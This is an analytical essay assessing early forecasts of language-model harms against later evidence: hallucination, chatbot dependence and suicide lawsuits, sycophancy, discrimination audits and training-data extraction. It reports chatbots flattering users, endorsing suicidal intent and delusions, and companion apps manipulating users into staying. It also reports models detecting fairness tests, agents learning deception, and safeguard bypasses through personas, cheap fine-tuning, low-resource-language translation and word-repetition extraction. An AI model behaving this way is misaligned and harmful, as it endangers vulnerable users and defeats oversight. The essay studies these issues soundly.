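Weidinger and colleagues anticipated part of this when they warned that as models improved at some tasks, users might become more likely to believe the models' mistakes in others. For example, a lawyer who has seen a model give 50 correct citations in a row has less reason to look up the next one.

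### Verdict

The forecast of false information was about right. Both versions gave the risk substantial weight, with full entries, and the harm has been common. It also appeared early, as the "observed" label implied, and *Mata v. Avianca* followed within a year of the 2022 paper. The forecast got the basic mechanism right but left out the way tests reward guessing.

**The 2022 paper under-predicted invented court citations.** Its legal examples were people who break the law after bad advice. Nothing in its account of legal harm resembles a professional citing fictitious cases in a court filing, which has become the best-documented harm from hallucination. The consequences have mostly been modest, so this error is smaller than the one on fraud.

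**The evidence is still too thin to judge the forecasts of medical harm.** Bad advice from language models has injured people, but too few cases are documented to estimate the scale, and trials show both benefits and failures.

The claim that larger models alone would not solve the problem has held up so far. Systems much larger than those of 2022, with search and further training, still gave voters wrong dates in 2026. The effect of size is hard to isolate, though, because models improved in several ways at once.

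## Trust in humanlike chatbots, dependence and self-harm

Some people use a chatbot more as a friend or counsellor than as a source of information. DeepMind's taxonomy classed the possible harms of this use as human-computer interaction harms, separate from those of false information.

### Warnings from 2021 and 2022

Weidinger and colleagues described three risks of talking to a humanlike chatbot. People might credit it with empathy or competence it doesn't have and rely on it when that is unsafe. They might tell it things they would otherwise keep private. The chatbot might also exploit common human biases to nudge, deceive or manipulate them. In 2022 the authors labelled all three risks "anticipated" and gave each a single paragraph. They excluded psychotherapy chatbots but covered general-purpose ones and mentioned companionship as a possible use.

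Only the overreliance risk depends on a mistaken belief about the machine. People may confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't a person and won't judge them. They may also respond to it socially, and so be open to manipulation, even when they know it is software. Weidinger and colleagues cited an experiment as evidence that a chatbot could learn to manipulate. Two AI systems that negotiated with each other learned to deceive, without anyone designing them to, because deception helped them reach their goals.

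In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) described instigator, yea-sayer and impostor effects, which came closer to the cases that later reached the courts. Their example of an instigator was Microsoft's Tay, which posted offensive messages in 2016. They warned that a yea-sayer might agree with statements that suggest self-harm. For the impostor effect, they cited an earlier experiment in which a person taking an opioid painkiller asked Apple's Siri how much they could drink that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then.

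They thought cleaner training data might reduce the instigator effect, but that avoiding the yea-sayer and impostor effects requires a system to recognise dangerous situations. They also noted that developers often judged chatbots by how engaging they were, which ignored safety. They imagined a companion that always tells people what they most want to hear, which might comfort millions of people and harm a handful, and asked whether society should regulate it like a drug.

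Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the AI industry, made the most specific forecast. In a piece he wrote in August 2022, which *Wired* published that December, he predicted that the first chatbot-related death would come in 2023, perhaps by suicide. He expected the cause to be hard to prove.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In March 2023 Belgian media reported the suicide of a man who had talked intensely for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on the open language model GPT-J. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Marcus thought it might have contributed but was "certainly not" wholly responsible, since the man was already vulnerable.

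Marcus's forecast was easier to fulfil than it sounds. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by early 2023, and in any group that large some people will die by suicide within a few months. It was uncertain whether anyone would credibly link one of those deaths to a chatbot. Still, he made the forecast three months before ChatGPT came out, and few other forecasters of the time named an event and a year.

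The first prominent American lawsuit followed in October 2024, when Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI companion chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal court allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the company's founders, agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The Garcia case ended before the court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

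Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. A California court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve of them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion for coordination discussed eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

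Several of the allegations closely match the effects that Dinan and colleagues described. In one possible yea-sayer case, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it allegedly replied with an approving farewell (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT stoked an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life in 2025 (Dupré, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, 2026). In a possible impostor case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

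In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. They allege that the company tried to make people dependent, and they cite as evidence that some of its models tend to agree with and flatter users (sycophancy) and imitate human emotion (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people go beyond those of many competitors. Complaints give one side's account, and plaintiffs choose which parts of a long conversation to quote.

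### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how common such conversations are. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, so small percentages represent many people:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
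|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warned that looking for rare events produces false alarms. For example, if 0.05% of users showed signs of psychosis, and the company's system caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.025% of everyone else, it would flag 0.07% of users, and more than a third of those flags would be false alarms.

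The first two rows count people in distress, whatever the cause. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to US government surveys. A service with 800 million users would have many such users even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, can't exist without the chatbot, but it is not always harmful.

OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. For emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the standards and chose unusually hard cases, so these results don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

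OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that breaks the company's rules many messages later in a long conversation. Someone who confides in a chatbot for hours a day is therefore more likely to encounter this failure than someone who asks one question.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

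Sycophancy comes largely from the way developers turn a language model into a chatbot. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

Training can amplify even a mild preference. Suppose a chatbot can give only two replies to a message, one agreeable and one critical. Under a standard form of this training, taken to its optimum:

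new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of people who prefer the agreeable reply, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. If the chatbot starts out giving each reply half the time, 60% of people prefer agreement and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot would agree 98% of the time. Real training mixes in other goals and stops short of the optimum, but this preference still pushes the chatbot towards agreement.

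In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that, in a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's existing views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that unintentionally made it flatter users excessively. It praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and users in a trial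 seemed to like the new version.

The update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain most of the alleged harm. In one entry Atherton added to the AI Incident Database in 2026, GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide in late March 2025, four weeks before the update. If the allegation is true, ordinary versions of the model could be dangerously agreeable too.

### Mistaken beliefs and sycophancy

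The 2022 paper explains overreliance as the result of users mistaking a chatbot for something more human or more capable than it is. Sycophancy results from the chatbot's training and can affect even users who fully understand that they are talking to software. One remedy that Weidinger and colleagues suggested was to filter out a chatbot's references to itself, which might make it seem less like a person, but a chatbot filtered this way can still confirm a user's delusion.

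However, sycophancy can be more harmful when users mistake a chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion. For example, a user might think there is a 20% chance that strangers are following him and ask a chatbot whether he is right. If he assumes that it agrees with 95% of true suspicions and only 10% of false ones, its agreement should make him about 70% sure. But if it actually agrees with 90% of false suspicions, its agreement is almost worthless as evidence, and he should be only about 21% sure.

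Experiments suggest that people do make this mistake. In 2025 Myra Cheng, who co-wrote DeepMind's taxonomy, and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers higher, so developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

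The manipulation risk in the 2022 paper comes closer to sycophancy, since it involves a system that learns to influence people because doing so achieves a goal. Weidinger and colleagues expected the system to learn deception, and did not describe the simpler possibility that users would reward it for agreeing with them. Dinan and colleagues described chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which they called the yea-sayer effect, and the danger of judging chatbots by engagement. But they attributed the effect mainly to the chatbots' lack of understanding, and later models that understood conversations much better could still be sycophantic.

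### Companionship and dependence

Companion chatbots have become common, especially among the young. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used one. Dependence often follows the kind of disclosure that the 2022 paper anticipated. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, users tended to express dependence after they had shared personal problems and received support. (A later section covers what can happen to the private information itself.)

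*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of how six companion apps responded when users said goodbye. Five tried to keep users talking with manipulative tactics, such as making them feel guilty, and these tactics increased engagement. This is good evidence for the forecast that humanlike chatbots would nudge and manipulate people, although the harm from one prolonged conversation is small.

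Dependence becomes most visible when a company changes its product. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) notes that users of the companion app Replika reported intense feelings of loss after such changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

It is less clear whether chatbots make people lonelier. In the largest early trial, published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may have chatted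 more. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end of the study but also socialised slightly less. Without a group that didn't use a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

A smaller trial did have such a group. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano at Princeton randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. But participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, which gives some support to the 2022 account of mistaken beliefs.

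Other studies report benefits. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for therapy and monitored closely. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, more than in the group still waiting for access. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. One study described in *Irresponsible Counselors* found users who were less lonely but showed more problematic use.

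### Did chatbots cause the harm?

People may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely or unwell. In Maples and colleagues' survey, 90% of the Replika users were lonely, far more than among comparable students. Coincidence also accounts for some of the cases. At the world average of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly beforehand, and their families would naturally search those conversations for an explanation.

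This argument shows that a death after a chatbot conversation is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, but it doesn't rule out that chatbots contributed to some deaths. Some of the complaints describe people with no known history of mental illness. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who allegedly came to see death as freedom after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. A chatbot could also worsen an existing crisis, and a person's vulnerability would make that more likely.

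The reassuring trials can't settle the question either, because they are too small to detect rare harm. Even if none of 981 participants suffered a serious crisis, a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of participants) means the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Among 800 million users, that would be about 2.4 million people. Researchers also can't learn much about people who talk to a chatbot all night for weeks by studying volunteers who chat for a few minutes a day.

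The evidence best fits chatbots having small or mixed effects on most users and making things much worse for a few, though nobody knows how many. A more informative study would compare similar users before and after a change in how a model responds to people in crisis. OpenAI has the data to do this, but outside researchers don't.

### A growing share of incidents

These harms were slow to appear in incident databases. In Rao and colleagues' count from January 2025, overreliance and loss of human agency made up only about 2% of incidents. Booth reported that incidents involving human-computer interaction, including chatbot-related psychosis, rose during 2025, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell. Williams and Scurrell reported that total recorded incidents grew from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, so a category had to grow by more than 55% to increase its share.

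By mid-2026, Atherton had placed 11 of 148 new entries, or 7%, in a group covering chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. The increase from 2% to 7% is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the categories differ and Atherton had deliberately added some older chatbot cases. Four of the 11 entries concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about an attack or a killing, which is closer to malicious use than to dependence.

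### Verdict

The 2022 paper under-predicted harm from humanlike chatbots. It described three such risks only briefly, in a section that mentions neither suicide nor delusions. Dependence on chatbots has since become common enough for OpenAI to measure it, and dozens of lawsuits allege deaths or serious psychological harm. The size of the error depends on how many of those allegations are true, and the forecast will look closer to right if chatbots turn out to have caused very few of the deaths.

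The "anticipated" label was right about timing, since the Belgian case came nine months after the paper. The forecasts about disclosure and manipulation have held up well. The account of overreliance was incomplete because it focused on what users believed about the chatbot and missed how their approval would shape its answers. The paper's exclusion of psychotherapy chatbots only partly excuses this gap, since many of the alleged victims were using a general-purpose chatbot.

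Dinan and colleagues' yea-sayer and impostor effects fit the later cases better than any item in DeepMind's list. Marcus correctly predicted when the first reported death would come, but in a later post he acknowledged that he "did not foresee" AI-induced delusions. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in August 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, almost two years before such cases became widely known.

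## Stereotypes, toxic language and unequal performance

Training on human preferences made chatbots much less likely to insult people, though more likely to flatter them. Insults, slurs, stereotypes and poor performance in some languages were among the best-documented harms of 2021. Weidinger and colleagues labelled all four risks in their discrimination group "observed", and no other group had as much evidence or as much weight in the forecasts. Rao and colleagues found that developers also focused on technical issues such as bias and safety when describing the risks of their own models.

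Researchers got most of this evidence by prompting a model and counting the offensive answers. Abubakar Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist". When they gave it the opening "Two Muslims walked into a", 66 of 100 continuations involved violence. GPT-3 also portrayed female characters as more domestic than male ones. DeepMind's own researchers found it "straightforward to get Gopher to generate toxic or harmful statements".

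Weidinger and colleagues distinguished between demeaning descriptions of a group and unfair decisions that deny its members jobs or other opportunities. Tests in 2021 mostly measured the first kind of harm, because few people were using language models to make decisions.

### Toxic language

The 2022 paper suggested removing toxic text from the training data, training models further on better examples and filtering their output. Developers did all of this and added training on human preferences. In early 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. Without those instructions the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

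Later models improved much more. RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, measures how often a model writes something toxic when given the beginning of a sentence from the web. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on this test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The forecast about toxic language is the best candidate for a self-defeating forecast. Developers took specific steps to reduce toxic output, which then fell on a test from research that Weidinger and colleagues had cited as evidence of the danger. The danger was still real, because models produce such text when someone weakens their safeguards. In 2023, Ameet Deshpande and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to speak as a particular person could make its output up to six times as toxic. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's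 safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. DeepMind's list explains only part of the improvement, because the failure of Microsoft's Tay in 2016 had already given companies a commercial reason to act.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. xAI blamed new instructions, live for 16 hours, and said the underlying model had not changed. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. These few sentences undid much of the effect of its training. Still, the episode was short, and it caused an outcry partly because people no longer expected this from a major chatbot.

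Toxicity filters, one of the remedies, often misjudge the language of marginalised groups, as Weidinger and colleagues had warned. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of documents in one major dataset. The models that score replies during preference training also tend to give the dialect lower scores.

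### Open and hidden prejudice

Preference training has done less to reduce prejudice that a model doesn't state openly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method that linguists use on people. The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

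GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, but all negative ones when they supplied only the dialect. These hidden stereotypes were worse than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933, when such surveys began. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty for them more often. The gap between open and hidden prejudice was widest in the models trained on human preferences, probably because people rating replies can easily spot a slur but not a slightly lower opinion of someone's intelligence.

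Newer models also show dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Bias against African American English grew when a model rated both tweets together, as it might when ranking candidates. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect, which suggests that open prejudice also remained. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar bias in ten models, which linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing.

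### Hiring audits

Hiring is an obvious place to look for the second kind of harm, unfair decisions. Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names, and researchers now test language models the same way.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or White name, plus further pairs that differed by gender. These are four of the results, in percentage points:

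| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of White names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No clear gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5's preference for White names was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black ones. Models that simply mirrored their training text would probably not have changed direction like this. Gao and colleagues think later training caused the reversal, but they didn't test that.

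A gap of two percentage points can be trivial or serious, depending on how selective the employer is. If a model advances 50% of one group and 48% of another, the second group's rate is 96% of the first's. If it advances 8% and 6%, the ratio is 75%, which is below the 80% threshold that American regulators adopted in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination.

Audits of the newest models have found even less bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any measured effect of race. But when applications differed only in the name, the models usually identified the task as a fairness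 test and always ranked the candidates as equal. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew their ranking results from applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test without prompting.

Real applications contain other clues besides a name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same qualifications but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, most of them older, gave average salary estimates that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Much of the gap came from the descriptive words. When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

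Keita and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in which adding realistic context to the prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six downloadable models gave women lower scores when a job advert used assertive language. The effect size was 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison went the same way. Phrases that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with much larger effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76.

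The audits differ on which group benefits. But bias against women and minorities appears mostly in older or smaller models, and more often when the prompt contains richer clues to a person's identity than a name. An audit that changes only the name could therefore find no bias in a model that is unfair in practice.

### Lawsuits over automated hiring

In the most important case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Workday trained its tools on information about employers' existing staff, and that the tools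 may therefore have reproduced old biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

The judge rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools had an unequal effect. The court also accepted that employers might have delegated enough of their screening to Workday to make it their "agent" (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). This reasoning could make software companies liable as well as employers.

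More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them. It also argued that applicants reported the same rejections and silence whether or not employers had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not), according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The next hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

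Even a win for the plaintiffs would be weak evidence for DeepMind's forecast. Mobley sued three months after ChatGPT came out, so employers had almost certainly rejected most of his applications without using a modern chatbot. A hiring tool trained on a company's past hires can also be biased without learning stereotypes from the web.

### Bias that nobody can see

Booth found that reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, but some of the decline may have occurred because the press shifted its coverage from facial recognition and content moderation to deepfakes.

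Discrimination is also unusually hard to report, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. One exception was an applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup, who applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger candidate. The company's software had been automatically rejecting women over 55 and men over 60, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000. That was a simple age rule, which one person could expose with two applications. A language model with a slight preference would be much harder to catch. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, an investigator needs roughly this many applicants in each group:

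n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of applicants who pass and d is the gap. If about half the applicants pass and the gap is two percentage points, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 10,000. Only employers and software companies have that much data, and even their data may lack the relevant details. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data the company handed over didn't include it.

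Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

Even when a case becomes public, the databases may count it as a single event. The OECD monitor's entry, *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), records a June 2026 ruling in the Workday case as one incident, although the proposed classes could include millions of people. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the judge "largely upheld" the claims, but the judge had only allowed them to continue. The fall in reports is therefore very weak evidence that discrimination has fallen.

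### Languages and dialects

Weidinger and colleagues expected models to work worse in languages with little digital text, such as Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 2023, GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 62.0% in Telugu, a major Indian language. In 24 of the 26 other languages tested, it did better than GPT-3.5 had done in English, so most of these languages were only about one model generation behind English. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did about 98% as well in Spanish as in English on a similar test, but only about 80% as well in Yoruba, which has more than 40 million speakers.

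These tests miss other disadvantages. The 2022 paper noted that the way models split text into tokens seemed to suit English. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues later found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, which makes a model slower and more expensive to use in the language that needs more. Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 79% of the time by translating requests into languages such as Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English.

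Differences also persist within English. Eve Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English and found that the models understood some dialects less well and gave their speakers worse answers.

### Exclusionary norms and female voices

The 2022 paper warned that a model might treat one way of living as normal, for instance by defining a family as a married man and woman with their biological child. It also warned that a model might keep reflecting the values of the time when its training data was collected. Web search and regular new versions have made outdated values a less serious problem. The bias towards one way of living now comes partly from preference training, which adds the values of the people who rate the replies. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that this training moved the answers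 towards the views of liberal, well-educated people.

Female-voiced assistants have become a smaller concern. Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English in 2021, before DeepMind published its first report, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT's voice feature in 2023 with a choice of five voices. But the stereotype has not vanished. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. Johansson had played a seductive AI assistant in the film *Her*.

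### Verdicts

**The forecasts overestimated toxic language from chatbots.** The harm appeared early and through the predicted mechanism, but major chatbots now rarely produce abuse unprompted. Developers prevented much of the harm, so the overestimate does not reflect poor judgement. This assessment would change if more companies loosened their safeguards, as xAI did.

**It is too early to say whether the forecast of discrimination was right.** Models have hidden stereotypes, as the forecast implied, but no court or official study has established how many people have lost a job or a home because of them. The predicted mechanism explains GPT-3.5's bias towards White names and the bias against dialects, but not why several later models favour Black and female candidates. Employers' screening records, with applicants' race, age and gender attached, would be more useful for judging the forecast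 than another audit with invented résumés.

**The forecast of unequal performance was about right.** Language models have performed worse in some languages from the start, mainly because those languages have little training text, as predicted. The gap affects very large numbers of people. It has narrowed, but speakers of languages and dialects with little training data still get a worse product and often pay more for it.

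## Leaked and inferred private information, and surveillance

The web pages used to train language models contain names, phone numbers and home addresses. Weidinger and colleagues warned that models would repeat such details, and labelled this risk "observed". They cited GPT-2, which had reproduced contact details, and GitHub Copilot, which had revealed working API keys (passwords that let one program use another).

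The 2021–2022 forecasts labelled two related risks "anticipated". A model might correctly infer private facts about someone, such as their religion or sexual orientation, even if its training data contained nothing about that person. Governments might also use models to make mass surveillance and censorship cheaper. Sifting through people's messages had once taken millions of analysts, and the 2021 report suggested that a model could learn from a few examples to identify political dissent.

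The forecast that people would confide in humanlike chatbots also bears on privacy.

### Extracting training data from a model

The GPT-2 evidence came from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had the model write 600,000 passages and searched these for memorised text. A model gives memorised text an unusually high probability, but it does the same for clichés and repeated phrases. To tell them apart, the researchers compared GPT-2's probabilities with another measure of how predictable each passage was, such as a smaller model:

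score = p(passage | large model) / p(passage | small model)

A high score suggests that the large model has memorised the passage. A cliché scores low because both models give it a high probability. Carlini and colleagues picked 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 were word-for-word copies of training text. Sixteen contained the contact details of private individuals. The copied text all came from the public web, but a model can preserve pages that their owners have since deleted. In one test the largest GPT-2 memorised 18 times as much as the smallest, and the researchers expected leaks to get worse as models grew.

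Turning a model into a chatbot makes memorised text harder to extract but doesn't remove it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. This made it abandon its usual style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate.

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (personally identifiable information). They gave seven small, downloadable models the 200 tokens that come before an email address or phone number on a real web page, and checked whether the model continued with the right one. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B correctly gave 7% of 4,695 email addresses and 13% of 3,000 phone numbers. Prompts translated into French still recovered 59% of the leaked email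 addresses, so a safeguard that works only in English may not be enough.

These results overstate the risk. Someone who has the exact text before a phone number probably also has the page with the number on it. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English text, the models leaked only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses. The models also made up many addresses. In French, 2,370 of the Llama model's answers contained an email address, but only 195 gave the right one, and a stranger would have no easy way of telling which ones were right.

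Some of the correct answers may also have been good guesses. A model that reads about Jane Smith at a company called Acme could produce jane.smith@acme.com without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this problem with Wikipedia. Their model correctly continued 7.5% of passages from its training data for ten tokens, but it also did so for 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text. Earlier estimates of how much of their training data models memorise vary widely, from 0.1% to 10% of sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). (Memorised books raise copyright questions, which the next section covers.)

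Documented victims of memorisation are hard to find. South Korea's Lee Luda chatbot gave out real names and bank account numbers, but it was quoting stored messages rather than reproducing memorised training text. The country's privacy regulator found that Luda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences from real people's messages.

### Leaks from ordinary use

People have exposed far more private information through ordinary use of chatbots. In spring 2023 Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company soon banned such tools. Apple warns investors in its 2025 annual report that confidential information typed into AI tools could reach competitors, as *Unmitigated?* (2026) notes.

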